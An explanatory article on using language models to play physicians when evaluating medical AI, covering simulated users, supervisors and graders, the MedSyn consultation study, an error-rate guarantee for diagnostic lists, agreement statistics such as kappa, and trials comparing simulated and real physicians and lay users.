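# Language models playing physicians in the evaluation of medical AI

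## What a simulated clinician replaces

A simulated clinician is a large language model, the kind of text-generating program behind ChatGPT, that a researcher has told to act as a physician. It fills a role that a human physician would have in a real evaluation or in everyday practice. Developers of medical AI use it to measure the performance of another AI, the system under test.

A diagnostic assistant is a tool for physicians, so a proper test needs physicians to read its suggestions, question them and settle on a diagnosis. Physicians' time is scarce and expensive, while a developer may have a new version to test every week. So the developer writes a persona prompt, an instruction telling a second model that it is, say, an experienced emergency physician, and has that model consult the assistant instead. Whether the score holds when real physicians use the assistant depends on which part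 of the physician's work the second model took over and on what the developer wants to conclude.

### User, supervisor and grader

A simulated clinician can replace a user who consults the AI and then decides. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play a physician and a DeepSeek model to play the decision-support system. Each model received a different part of a synthetic patient's record, known as an information split. The simulated physician saw the patient's demographics and a few early symptoms, while the assistant saw other findings and no demographics. In each round, the simulated physician named two candidate diagnoses, read the assistant's reply, and then changed its pair, asked for clarification or ended the session. In *MedSyn*, by Sayin, Schlicht and colleagues, a model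 playing the chief physician likewise consults an assistant model. The simulated physician makes the final decision in both designs, so the score depends on both the quality of the advice and how the simulated physician used it.

A supervisor corrects the AI's work before it reaches the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with human supervisors. The system, a version of Google's diagnostic chatbot AMIE, interviews the patient without giving individual medical advice, then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both, edits them where needed, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician remains accountable for the decision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026)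 cites an example of much tighter supervision, the insurer Alan's chatbot Mo, where a physician has to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

A model can do some of this correcting. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used GPT-5.5 to imitate clinicians' edits to AI-drafted summaries of hospital stays, because no public collection of real edits exists. The model edited each draft to match a clinician's summary for the same patient, first in clinical content and then in style. They wanted training data, but a developer could use the same method to test how an AI performs under supervision. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, argues that once an AI starts to act in clinical workflows, evaluation should shift from the quality of its answers to the quality of its actions under human oversight. On that view, the test partly measures the supervisor's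 competence.

The grader takes no part in the consultation and only marks its output. In the CRAFT-MD framework (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*), a model grader receives two disease names and answers yes or no to whether the tested system's diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis, the one that counts as correct. Other graders score empathy, safety or the quality of history-taking, where there is no single right answer.

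A model that does well in one of these roles may do badly in another. The best direct evidence comes from customer service, where Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The simulated customers held the conversations and then rated them. Among the sixteen models in the main comparison, Claude 3 Haiku gave the ratings closest to people's but had the conversational style least like theirs. Testing a model as a grader therefore doesn't show how well it simulates a user.

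### The doctor agent

Many medical benchmarks include a "doctor agent", which is usually the model being tested rather than a simulated clinician. In *AutoMedic*, Oh, Park and Kim (2025) turn examination questions into virtual patients. A doctor agent interviews the patient, requests test results from a model acting as clinical staff, and answers the original question. The paper calls the doctor agent "the sole subject of our evaluation". Other benchmarks, including AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, use the same design. *ClinicalMC* (2026) keeps GPT-4o-mini as patient and examiner and tests each model in turn as the doctor, and *CP-Env* (2025) gives the physician's role to the model under evaluation. In *MEDPI*, Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026) ran nine models as "Doctor AI" through 7,097 conversations with simulated patients.

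These benchmarks may simulate the patient, the laboratory and the grader, but the doctor agent is the system being tested. It does not replace a consulting physician, because the evaluation never included one.

The two differ in what a changed score means when a different model plays the doctor. In *AutoMedic*, the change is the finding, because the model playing the doctor is the one being tested. In a study with a simulated user, the assistant being tested has stayed the same, so the change is measurement error, which can be large. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept one customer-service agent fixed on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

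The distinction also limits what a doctor agent's good performance can show. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of AI second opinions, warns that a model that performs well on its own does not guarantee a better team of physician and AI. A plausible second opinion may also move a physician from a right answer to a wrong one, which a benchmark that tests the model alone cannot detect.

### The case for simulation

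Johri and colleagues report that CRAFT-MD, which uses models to play the patients and grade the results, gets through 10,000 conversations in 48 to 72 hours, plus 15 to 16 hours of expert review. They estimate that people would need about 500 hours to act the patients and another 650 hours or so to evaluate the results, before counting recruitment. That is roughly seventy times as much human work. CRAFT-MD does not simulate a physician using an assistant, but the same argument applies there. Consulting an assistant over several rounds should take a physician longer than the three minutes that Johri and colleagues allow for each acted conversation, and a physician's hour costs more than an actor's.

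Cost limits how often a developer can test. Fajardo and colleagues observe that evaluations with trained actors and human examiners end up as "occasional audits", too slow to guide development from one version to the next. Cost also limits the checks on automated methods. For *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025), twelve senior physicians checked a model grader on only 100 instances of each measure, which the paper attributes to the cost of physicians' time.

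Repeatability may be the better argument for simulation. A developer can run a model on the same case as often as they like, with no advice, good advice, or deliberately flawed advice, without earlier runs affecting later ones. Physicians remember the cases they have worked through, so human trials need many more participants to make the same comparisons. Simulation also spares patients the risk of early versions, a benefit that Johri and colleagues stress. This benefit counts for less when the alternative is a trial in which physicians read written cases, since that puts no patients at risk either.

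For some purposes a simulated physician need not resemble a real one. Noorani and colleagues proved that their method keeps two error rates near chosen targets whatever the user does: how often the AI drops a correct diagnosis that the user already had, and how often it fails to supply one that the user missed. The simulated consultations tested the method on a long run of varied cases, and almost any simulated user would have been adequate for that. Estimating how much real physicians would gain is a different matter, and the researchers acknowledge that simulation cannot fully capture human trust, fatigue or reliance on rules of thumb. Their human experiment had 50 online participants count shapes in pictures, so the medical part of the evidence still includes no physicians.

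### What a valid stand-in has to reproduce

A simulated clinician may be good enough to support one conclusion and useless for another, so its validity depends on the claim being made. Four claims cover most of what developers want to say.

| Claim | The developer's question | What must match the result with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same ranking | Which of these assistants is best? | The order of the systems |
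| Same size of benefit | How much does the assistant help? | The difference between scores with and without it |
| Same errors | Where does it go wrong in use? | The cases that fail, and the way they fail |
| Same spread of judgements | How far would physicians differ? | The variation among physicians on the same case |

Ranking looks like the least demanding of these, and a model can get it nearly right while getting sizes badly wrong. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested models against an experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the matter up. The experiment had fifteen conditions, combining five subjects with three degrees of expressed certainty. One open model, Qwen2.5-72B, put the conditions in nearly the human order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would be identical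 order). But its rates of reliance were off by 30.9 percentage points on average, and its differences between subjects by 19.6 points. Assuming no difference between subjects would have given an error of only 4.6 points. The correlation also overstates how well the model did, because a rule that uses only people's average reliance at each degree of certainty reaches 0.94. Most of the ordering therefore reflects people's greater trust in confident answers.

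In the same experiment, simulated users did not reproduce the spread of people's choices. When the AI sounded moderately certain, 50 to 60% of people relied on its answer, depending on the subject, while Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini did so 86 to 99% of the time. A panel of such simulated users would show near-consensus where people were almost evenly divided. Wang and Hu tested open models from 2024, which are well behind today's best. Newer models may do better, although Zhou and colleagues found that, outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more faithful simulators.

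Simulation can also give a nearly correct average success rate while the rates for particular groups of tasks are far off. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks spread evenly over six levels of difficulty, so that their agent's success with simulated customers averaged 50%. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%. But on the tasks where the agent had never succeeded in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they then compared with people. Simulated customers also exposed different kinds of failure than people did, so a developer who fixed the failures seen in simulation could easily be fixing the wrong ones.

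### Why plausible dialogue is not enough

Researchers often validate a simulation by asking clinicians whether it reads well. For *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025), one licensed physician reviewed simulated consultations turn by turn, and the paper concludes that both the simulated doctor and patient have high fidelity. *ClinDEF* (2025) checked its simulated patients and examiners more carefully. Five clinicians reviewed 200 cases in five days for $750 in total and, by majority vote, judged 93.5% coherent and realistic. Jeong and colleagues asked nurse practitioners about 25 of GPT-5.5's simulated edits, and they judged that a practitioner might reasonably have made each one.

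Such checks catch gross failures and take little effort, but they establish none of the four claims. A reader judges one transcript at a time, whereas ranking, benefit, errors and spread are patterns across many cases and can be judged only by comparison with the same patterns in physicians. If a simulated physician accepted every suggestion and always gave a sensible clinical reason, each transcript would pass review. Yet the study's results would reflect the full effect of the assistant's advice, good and bad, as though no physician had been there.

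Jeong and colleagues do not claim that their simulated edits reproduce how clinicians edit. In 30,000 real encounters, they estimate that over 45% of the AI-drafted notes that clinicians edited contain at least one addition or change that the AI's inputs did not support. The clinician may have learned the information by examining the patient or speaking to a colleague. A simulated supervisor given only the AI's inputs has no way to make such corrections.

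Making a simulator sound more human can make it a less accurate substitute for people. Zhou and colleagues rewrote a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features of its conversation became more like people's, but its overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the error in predicting the agent's success with people rose from 0.18 to 0.29. They treat this as a small first experiment and warn that clinical conversations need their own human comparison.

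### Agreement beyond chance

The usual evidence for a grader is its rate of agreement with physicians, which can also mislead. Suppose two raters mark 100 answers. They agree that 85 are correct and 5 are wrong, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater marking five of those correct. Their raw agreement is 90%. But each rater marks 90 of the 100 answers correct, so two people marking at random in those proportions would still agree 82% of the time, 81% on "correct" (0.9 × 0.9) and 1% on "wrong" (0.1 × 0.1).

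Kappa is the statistic that removes this head start. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a program that marks every answer correct replaces one of the raters, it still agrees with the other rater on 90 answers out of 100, but its kappa is 0. When most answers are right, a grader that cannot recognise a wrong one can still have a high percentage of agreement.

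A model grader's kappa with physicians should also be compared with the kappa between physicians, because physicians do not agree perfectly with each other. *DischargeBench* (2026) tests AI systems that explain discharge instructions to patients. On one of its scales, the model grader reached a kappa of 0.600 with physicians, against 0.686 between physicians. For conversation quality, it used a related coefficient, which was high both between model and physician (0.82) and between physicians (0.87), but the corresponding rank correlations were only 0.21 and 0.28. The raters agreed on how good the conversations were in general but could not reliably say which were better, so a developer choosing between two similar systems would get little help from the model or from the physicians. *GAUGE* (2026) describes another problem in customer service, where people's satisfaction bears little relation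 to whether the agent completed the task, so a model grader can match human ratings and still rank the agents in the wrong order.

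## Studies in which one model consults another

In the MedSyn simulation, the measured value of one assistant changed greatly depending on which model played the physician. Sayin and colleagues, who presented MedSyn as work in progress at a workshop in June 2025, kept the assistant fixed and had three different models play the chief physician.

### The MedSyn consultation

The cases come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of anonymised American hospital records. Sayin and colleagues kept 74,850 records that followed a common format, excluding those of patients who had died, and drew 1,000 at random.

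In each consultation, the physician model receives only the chief complaint, a short statement of why the patient came to hospital. The assistant, Meta's small open model Llama3 8B, receives the full clinical note, including the history of the illness, the physical examination and the test results. The physician model prompts the assistant for an initial evaluation, and the two exchange messages until the physician model ends the discussion. The physician model then writes a diagnosis with codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases.

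The persona prompt calls the physician model Dr. Ellis and the assistant Dr. Lee. Dr. Ellis must consult Dr. Lee, who has the more detailed note, and must account for every symptom. Time is limited, so messages should be concise and questions should not repeat. Once confident, Dr. Ellis must stop and write the diagnosis without asking Dr. Lee to draft or check it. The prompt doesn't specify Dr. Ellis's specialty or length of experience, or warn that Dr. Lee might be wrong. Dr. Lee's prompt asks for a preliminary diagnosis in the opening summary, so Dr. Ellis gets a proposed answer before asking about any particular finding.

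For comparison, each physician model also worked without the assistant, once with the chief complaint alone and once with the full note. Sayin and colleagues scored all three conditions against the codes in the patient's record. ICD-10 sorts diseases into broad chapters, such as endocrine and metabolic diseases, and into narrower categories, such as type 1 diabetes. The chapter-level score, F1, combines precision, the share of the predicted chapters that are in the record, with recall, the share of the recorded chapters that the model predicted:

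F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a record has codes in five chapters and the model names one of them and nothing else. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.2 and its F1 is 0.33. A sensible diagnosis can therefore have a low F1. The records average 5.6 codes because hospital physicians code chronic and past illnesses as well as the problem that brought the patient in.

This also makes F1 a rough measure of diagnosis. Physicians who read the transcripts noticed that the physician model sometimes gave a pre-existing condition as the main diagnosis. That mistake would usually raise the score, since the pre-existing condition is likely to be among the recorded codes.

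### One assistant, three measured benefits

The full-note score is a natural yardstick for the dialogue, since it is what the same physician model achieves when it reads everything for itself. The share of the gap that the dialogue closes is

(dialogue − complaint only) / (full note − complaint only)

With Llama3 70B as the physician, that is (0.34 − 0.23) / (0.35 − 0.23), or about 92%.

| Model playing the physician | Complaint only | Dialogue | Full note | Share of gap closed |
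|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Gemma2 27B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 70B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 20% |

The percentages are approximate because the scores have only two decimals. From rounding alone, the true figure could be anywhere from 83% to 100% for Llama3 70B and from 63% to 88% for Gemma2, Google's open model, so those ranges overlap. The range for DeepSeek-R1 is 10% to 30%, which is below both.

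A developer who had tested Llama3 8B as the assistant only with DeepSeek-R1 as the simulated physician would have seen almost no benefit and might have abandoned it. With Llama3 70B as the physician, the same assistant would have looked nearly as good as the full note. At the narrower level of disease categories, whether the assistant helped depended on which model played the physician. F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.12 with Llama3 70B, stayed at 0.10 with Gemma2, and fell from 0.07 to 0.06 with DeepSeek-R1.

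Much of the difference comes from how the models behaved in conversation. Llama3 70B averaged 19.2 turns per case and Gemma2 averaged 9.3, while DeepSeek-R1 often wrote its diagnosis with hardly any discussion, despite the explicit instruction to consult. When given the full note, however, DeepSeek-R1 had a category-level precision of 0.50, against 0.35 for Llama3 70B and 0.34 for Gemma2. A developer who picked the simulated physician for its diagnostic skill could easily have picked a model that often barely consulted.

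Real physicians ignore assistants too, so a model that rarely consults is not necessarily unrealistic. But a physician might ignore one because they distrust it, lack time or find the diagnosis obvious, and those reasons would vary from case to case, whereas DeepSeek-R1 failed to follow an instruction. Its 20% is no better an estimate of a sceptical physician's gain than Llama3 70B's 92% is of a trusting physician's.

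One way to remove this source of variation is to write the physician's side of the conversation in advance. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of models to turn MIMIC-IV records into 324 sessions, each with four physician requests. The requests become vaguer over the session, as a busy physician's might, with phrases such as "given all this" standing for everything discussed so far. A physician and trained annotators rated the sessions' realism at 4.37 out of 5 on average. Comparisons between assistants are cleaner because every assistant receives the same requests. However, the scripted physician cannot follow up on a strange answer and never makes a diagnosis. A model grader scores the assistant's replies, so the benchmark does not estimate how much a physician would gain from them.

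### What the information split builds in

MedSyn's physician model starts with a complaint, while its assistant starts with the whole note. The physician model can therefore improve simply by receiving information from the note, so even the 92% does not show that the assistant reasoned well. All three models had a slightly higher F1 when they read the full note than when they used the dialogue. An assistant that merely passed on part of the note would produce the same pattern.

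Chapter-level precision was slightly higher after dialogue than with the full note, at 0.82 versus 0.78 for Llama3 70B and 0.82 versus 0.80 for Gemma2. Recall was slightly lower after dialogue, at 0.23 versus 0.25 for Llama3 70B and 0.18 versus 0.20 for Gemma2. The most likely explanation is that the physician models listed fewer and safer codes after a conversation.

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, distinguish two reasons why a person and an AI might do better together than apart. They may hold different information, or they may differ in what they can do with the same information. In one of their experiments, the AI estimated house prices from tables of data, and participants saw its estimates along with house photographs that the AI did not have. In MedSyn, by contrast, the assistant has all the information the physician model has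 and more, so the physician model can add only its judgement.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person and an AI whose information overlaps to varying degrees. In the model, when the overlap is below one half, the assisted person outperforms both the unassisted person and the AI alone, provided the AI is not yet good enough to replace the person. As the overlap grows, this holds for a narrower range of AIs. This suggests that the designers of a simulation, who choose the overlap, can make a benefit likely before running any cases.

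There are good reasons to give the two sides different information. Sayin and colleagues point out that physicians rarely have time to study a whole note. A simulation in which both sides know everything is also unrealistic. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) found that models did better in simulated social interactions when they had everyone's information than when each side had only its own, as people do.

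The baseline is a bigger problem. The complaint-only score is too low a starting point for estimating what the assistant adds in practice, because no physician writes a discharge diagnosis from the chief complaint alone. Without an assistant, a physician would skim the note, examine the patient or ask a colleague. The prompt for the complaint-only condition may have lowered the score further, because it forbids assumptions beyond the note, which in this case contains only the complaint.

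### Controls that would separate facts from reasoning

MedSyn already includes complaint-only and full-note conditions. Adding four others would show where the gain comes from, and would be inexpensive because models play both roles.

| Added condition | Physician model has | Assistant has | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone | No part in the case | Full note | Whether the physician model improves on the assistant's own diagnosis |
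| Uninformed assistant | Complaint | Complaint | How much discussion helps without new facts |
| Facts only | Complaint | Full note, but may report findings only | How much the assistant's suggested diagnoses add to the findings |
| Both informed | Full note | Full note | Whether discussion improves on reading the note |

The most obvious gap is that Sayin and colleagues do not report how well the assistant, Llama3 8B, diagnosed from the note by itself. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Dr. Ellis improved on Dr. Lee's preliminary diagnosis, copied it or made it worse. Making it worse is a real possibility, since Hemmer and colleagues note that in the great majority of experiments with people, the person and the AI together did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

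If both models have the full note, discussion cannot improve the diagnosis by adding new facts about the patient. It could still help by making the physician model write more, since models often do better when they work at greater length. Letting the physician model reason alone for as long as the conversation lasts would show whether the extra length explains the improvement.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran controls of this kind outside medicine. Their groups, usually of four, choose between options such as evacuation routes. All members share some facts that point to a wrong answer, and each also holds a fact that the others lack. Together, those private facts point to the right answer. In another version of each task, a single member gets all the facts, which is equivalent to getting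 MedSyn's full note.

On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents answered correctly 3.7% of the time after ordinary discussion. When the researchers made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round, accuracy rose to 92.6%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 17.3% to 98.2%. The models could reason from the facts once they had them, but had failed to bring them out in conversation. Without the forced-disclosure results, the low scores would have looked like poor reasoning.

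Li and colleagues also gave three of their tasks to groups of people, so the same gap can be calculated as for MedSyn. People's accuracy was 12.5% before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% with full information, so discussion closed about 54% of the gap. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, against 73.3% with full information, and closed about 31%. With full information the agents did better than people, but they did worse when they had to get the facts from one another. Dr. Ellis has an easier job than these agents because he is told in the prompt that Dr. Lee knows more, and newer models may be better at asking. Still, the comparison gives some reason to doubt that a simulated physician gets as much information from an assistant as a real one would.

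*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a framework for measuring information directly. It estimates how much each available signal could improve a decision, and whether the person's or the AI's decisions contain information the other has not used. Applied to MedSyn, the framework might show how much of the note's useful content reached the final diagnosis.

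### A guarantee that holds for any user

Noorani and colleagues depend much less on their simulated physician, because their main result is a theorem about only the list of diagnoses in the assistant's reply. The theorem gives a guarantee on two error rates.

The first error is dropping a correct diagnosis that the physician already had. They call this counterfactual harm and count it in any round. The second is failing to supply a correct diagnosis that the physician missed. This is a failure of complementarity, and they check for it only in the last round.

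In the simulation, the assistant gives each possible diagnosis a probability. A diagnosis that the physician has named goes on the list if one minus its probability is no greater than a threshold, τ. A separate threshold applies to diagnoses that the physician has not named. After each case, the program learns the true diagnosis and adjusts τ:

new τ = max(0, τ + η × (E − ε))

Here E is 1 if the case involved counterfactual harm and 0 otherwise, ε is the rate of harm the user is willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. A harmful case raises τ, so later lists keep more of the physician's candidates, while a harmless case lowers τ slightly.

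The proof rests on a limit to how high τ can go. One minus a probability is never more than 1, so once τ reaches 1 the assistant keeps every diagnosis that the physician names and harm becomes impossible. τ can therefore never exceed 1 + η. Since every harmful case pushes it upwards, harmful cases cannot run far ahead of the accepted rate for long. Adding up the adjustments over T cases gives

share of cases with harm ≤ ε + (1 + η) / (ηT)

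With an accepted rate of 5% and an η of 0.05, the bound is 26% after 100 cases and about 7% after 1,000. The same argument covers failures of complementarity, which have their own threshold and accepted rate. The argument does not depend on how the physician chooses candidates, reads the list or ends the consultation, so the bound is the same for a stubborn physician as for the simulated one, GPT-4o-mini.

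An assistant with poor probability estimates can meet the guarantee by listing more and more diagnoses, since the theorem does not limit the list's length. The program must also learn the true diagnosis after every case, but a hospital may find this out late or never.

The bound is valid for any physician, but its practical meaning also depends on how often the physician had the right diagnosis. It counts harm as a share of all cases, including those in which the physician never had the right diagnosis. If the physician had it in 20% of cases, harm in 5% of all cases would mean that the assistant had left out a quarter of the physician's correct diagnoses.

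### Why accuracy has no such guarantee

The theorem applies to what appears on the assistant's list, but the final diagnosis depends on what the physician does with that list, so the choice of simulated physician matters as much here as in MedSyn.

Noorani and colleagues found that when they loosened the limit on harm, GPT-4o-mini abandoned correct first guesses more often, and that when they tightened the complementarity target, it recovered more of the diagnoses it had missed. The prompt encourages both behaviors. Its instructions to the simulated physician are that an unexpected suggestion probably has clinical evidence behind it, and that the physician should not "stubbornly repeat" its previous answer. The physician may stop only when its likely diagnosis appears on the assistant's list, although the consultation ends after six rounds regardless. A model given these instructions should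 follow the list closely. The size of any change in accuracy with real physicians depends on how closely they would follow it, which is an open question.

The printed prompts also leave it unclear whether the assistant can see the patient's demographics. According to the paper, it cannot. The template for the assistant's messages repeats this, but then inserts a field that the paper defines as the physician's information, including demographics. If the program filled in the field as defined, the assistant had all the information and only the physician lacked some, as in MedSyn. The program may have filled it in differently. This doesn't affect the theorem, but it changes what an accuracy figure from the simulation would mean.

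In the shape-counting experiment, the assistant's suggestions helped, but participants often missed the right count even when the assistant had listed it. Participants looked at a picture for one second, guessed the count as a range of three whole numbers, saw the assistant's suggested counts, and guessed again after a second look. With one version of the assistant, participants who had started without the right count ended with it in 35.8% of the trials in which the assistant supplied it, and in 6.4% of those in which it did not.

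With another version of the assistant, participants abandoned a correct guess in 5.1% of trials when the assistant had kept the right count on its list and in 35.3% when it had not. Some of that difference may reflect harder pictures, on which both the assistant and the participants were more likely to be wrong. The comparison between versions is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. That comparison also showed that participants abandoned more correct guesses when the assistant had a looser limit on harm.

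The two error rates affect people's decisions, at least when people count shapes. Unlike the participants, who had only a one-second glimpse, a physician has professional knowledge, a chart to reread and responsibility for the outcome. These differences might make a physician harder to mislead and harder to help than the participants were.

### What these simulations can establish

Simulated consultations are good at finding software faults before a developer asks for a physician's time. Sayin and colleagues found that most of the 25 open models they tried struggled to keep up a conversation over several turns. Some produced codes that do not exist, such as "M3459" for a flare of multiple sclerosis. The invented codes and DeepSeek-R1's failure to consult are faults in the simulated physician, and they would disappear once a real one took over. The faults worth finding are those in the assistant.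 Testing it with several physician models helps, because a failure that occurs with all of them suggests a fault in the assistant.

Stress tests don't need realistic simulated physicians. A developer could write one that accepts every suggestion, another that rejects them all and a third that leaves after one round. If real physicians always choose between their own answer and the assistant's, the simulated physician that accepts everything shows the most harm that wrong advice could do. It understates the possible benefit, because a physician who accepted only the good advice would do better.

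When an algorithm's guarantee has been proved, as Noorani and colleagues proved theirs, a simulation tests the code rather than the theorem. The error rates settled near their targets, whereas rates far above them would have meant the code was wrong.

Noorani and colleagues conclude that adjusting the two error rates can "predictably steer" a person's final decisions without a model of that person's behaviour. Their theorem covers only the error rates. They observed the steering with one simulated physician and in one counting task, and real physicians could respond differently.

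Sayin and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say that open models "hold promise" as physicians' assistants in real clinical settings. Their physician reviewers found the diagnoses made after dialogue more precise and complete than those made from the complaint alone, and singled out Gemma2's recognition of rare conditions such as Ludwig's angina, a dangerous infection of the floor of the mouth. These findings are reasonable grounds for a trial with physicians, which Sayin and colleagues proposed as the next step. Sayin, Vo Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one with seven physicians and the same information split, reported in *Human-LLM Dialogue Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Emergency Care*.

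## Trials with physicians using AI advice

Real physicians also seem to diagnose better when they can question the MedSyn assistant, though only seven have been tested. In a 2026 trial, Sayin and colleagues had three senior physicians and four residents diagnose 52 MIMIC-IV cases of varying difficulty in sessions with and without the assistant. The information split was the same as in the 2025 simulation.

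### Seven physicians and 52 cases

The residents improved on the hard cases. Blinded evaluators scored their correctness at 0.589 without the assistant and 0.734 with it. The share of completely correct diagnoses, standardised for difficulty, rose by 9.2 percentage points. The p-value for that rise was 0.071, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the assistant had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time.

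In automated scoring, "any-match" accuracy rose by 0.156 (p < 0.0001). This is stronger statistical evidence of improvement, but the measure is less strict. It gives credit for a single match, so a physician can raise it just by listing more conditions. The assistant probably did help these physicians, but the size of the benefit is uncertain on the strictest measure. As in the simulation, some of the benefit may come simply from having access to the record.

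The simulation's results were in the same direction, with dialogue raising the chapter-level F1 of all three physician models. The agreement is limited, though, because the simulation drew its cases at random and scored ICD-10 codes, whereas the trial used cases chosen to cover different levels of difficulty and had people evaluate the answers. A strict comparison would need the same cases, assistant and scoring rule in both. Comparing F1 gains means little unless the scoring is identical. The residents' F1 rose by 0.138 and Llama3 70B's chapter-level F1 rose by 0.11, but Llama3 70B gained less than half as much on the narrower disease categories.

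The trial also found a difference between senior physicians and residents that the simulation could not show, because Dr. Ellis had no stated seniority. Seniors asked targeted questions to test a hypothesis, while residents asked broader ones. The diagnoses of seniors and residents also agreed more often when they had the assistant, by 0.145 on the trial's measure of concordance. A panel of simulated physicians that reproduced the disagreement among unaided physicians could therefore still overstate the disagreement among physicians who share an assistant.

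### Lay users and their simulated replacements

Measuring how well a simulation predicts people's behavior requires testing both on the same cases with the same assistants. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Oxford with members of the public, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

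The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and assigned them at random to four groups. Three groups each had to consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses in total.

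Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of the human participants. They gave the model the scenario and the two questions, told it to act as the patient, and had it consult the same three assistants. They ran each scenario ten times with each assistant.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
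| Simulated users with the assistant | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with the assistant | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with an assistant chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Much of the explanation is in the transcripts. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out information the assistant needed. Participants also failed to use much of what the assistants told them. About 34% of the conditions the assistants suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those the participants finally listed, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

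The simulated users also lost some information in conversation, but far less. Their score on the course of action was almost the same as the assistants' score without a user. They were also much too uniform, choosing the right course of action either all ten times or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant.

Bean and colleagues used regression to test whether the simulation predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. These slopes are low partly because the simulated users were so uniform. Most of their scores were 0 or 100%, so a slope of 1 was never likely. For naming conditions, though, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation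 was no use to a developer for predicting where people would struggle. With ten scenarios per assistant, the margins of error are wide, up to 0.51 either way, and the experiment could have missed a modest relationship.

The size of this gap should not be carried over from lay users to physicians. A physician knows which symptoms to mention and can often recognise a good suggestion, so both kinds of loss ought to be smaller. The simulated patients probably did too well partly because a language model has medical knowledge that the public lacks, and a model playing a physician would not have that advantage. But it could go wrong in other ways, because physicians have reasons to overrule an assistant that lay users don't have, and some of those reasons are bad. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well a simulated physician would do. It is better evidence that a developer should not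 assume the simulation works, because this one followed an established method and still got the average, the variation and the difficult cases wrong.

### How physicians treat right and wrong advice

Two rates describe much of what a simulated physician has to imitate. Uptake of correct advice is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong adopts the AI's right answer. Resistance to wrong advice is the share in which a physician who was right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both with CORA, a dermatology assistant that looks up guidelines and textbooks and shows the passages it cites.

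Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts show who was right at the start of each of the 736 decisions.

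| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

Physicians switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions in which it could have corrected them, an uptake of 64.3%. Resistance was 64.6% (31 of 48). The physicians' accuracy improved by almost twelve points but remained below the 87.5% that CORA would have scored by itself.

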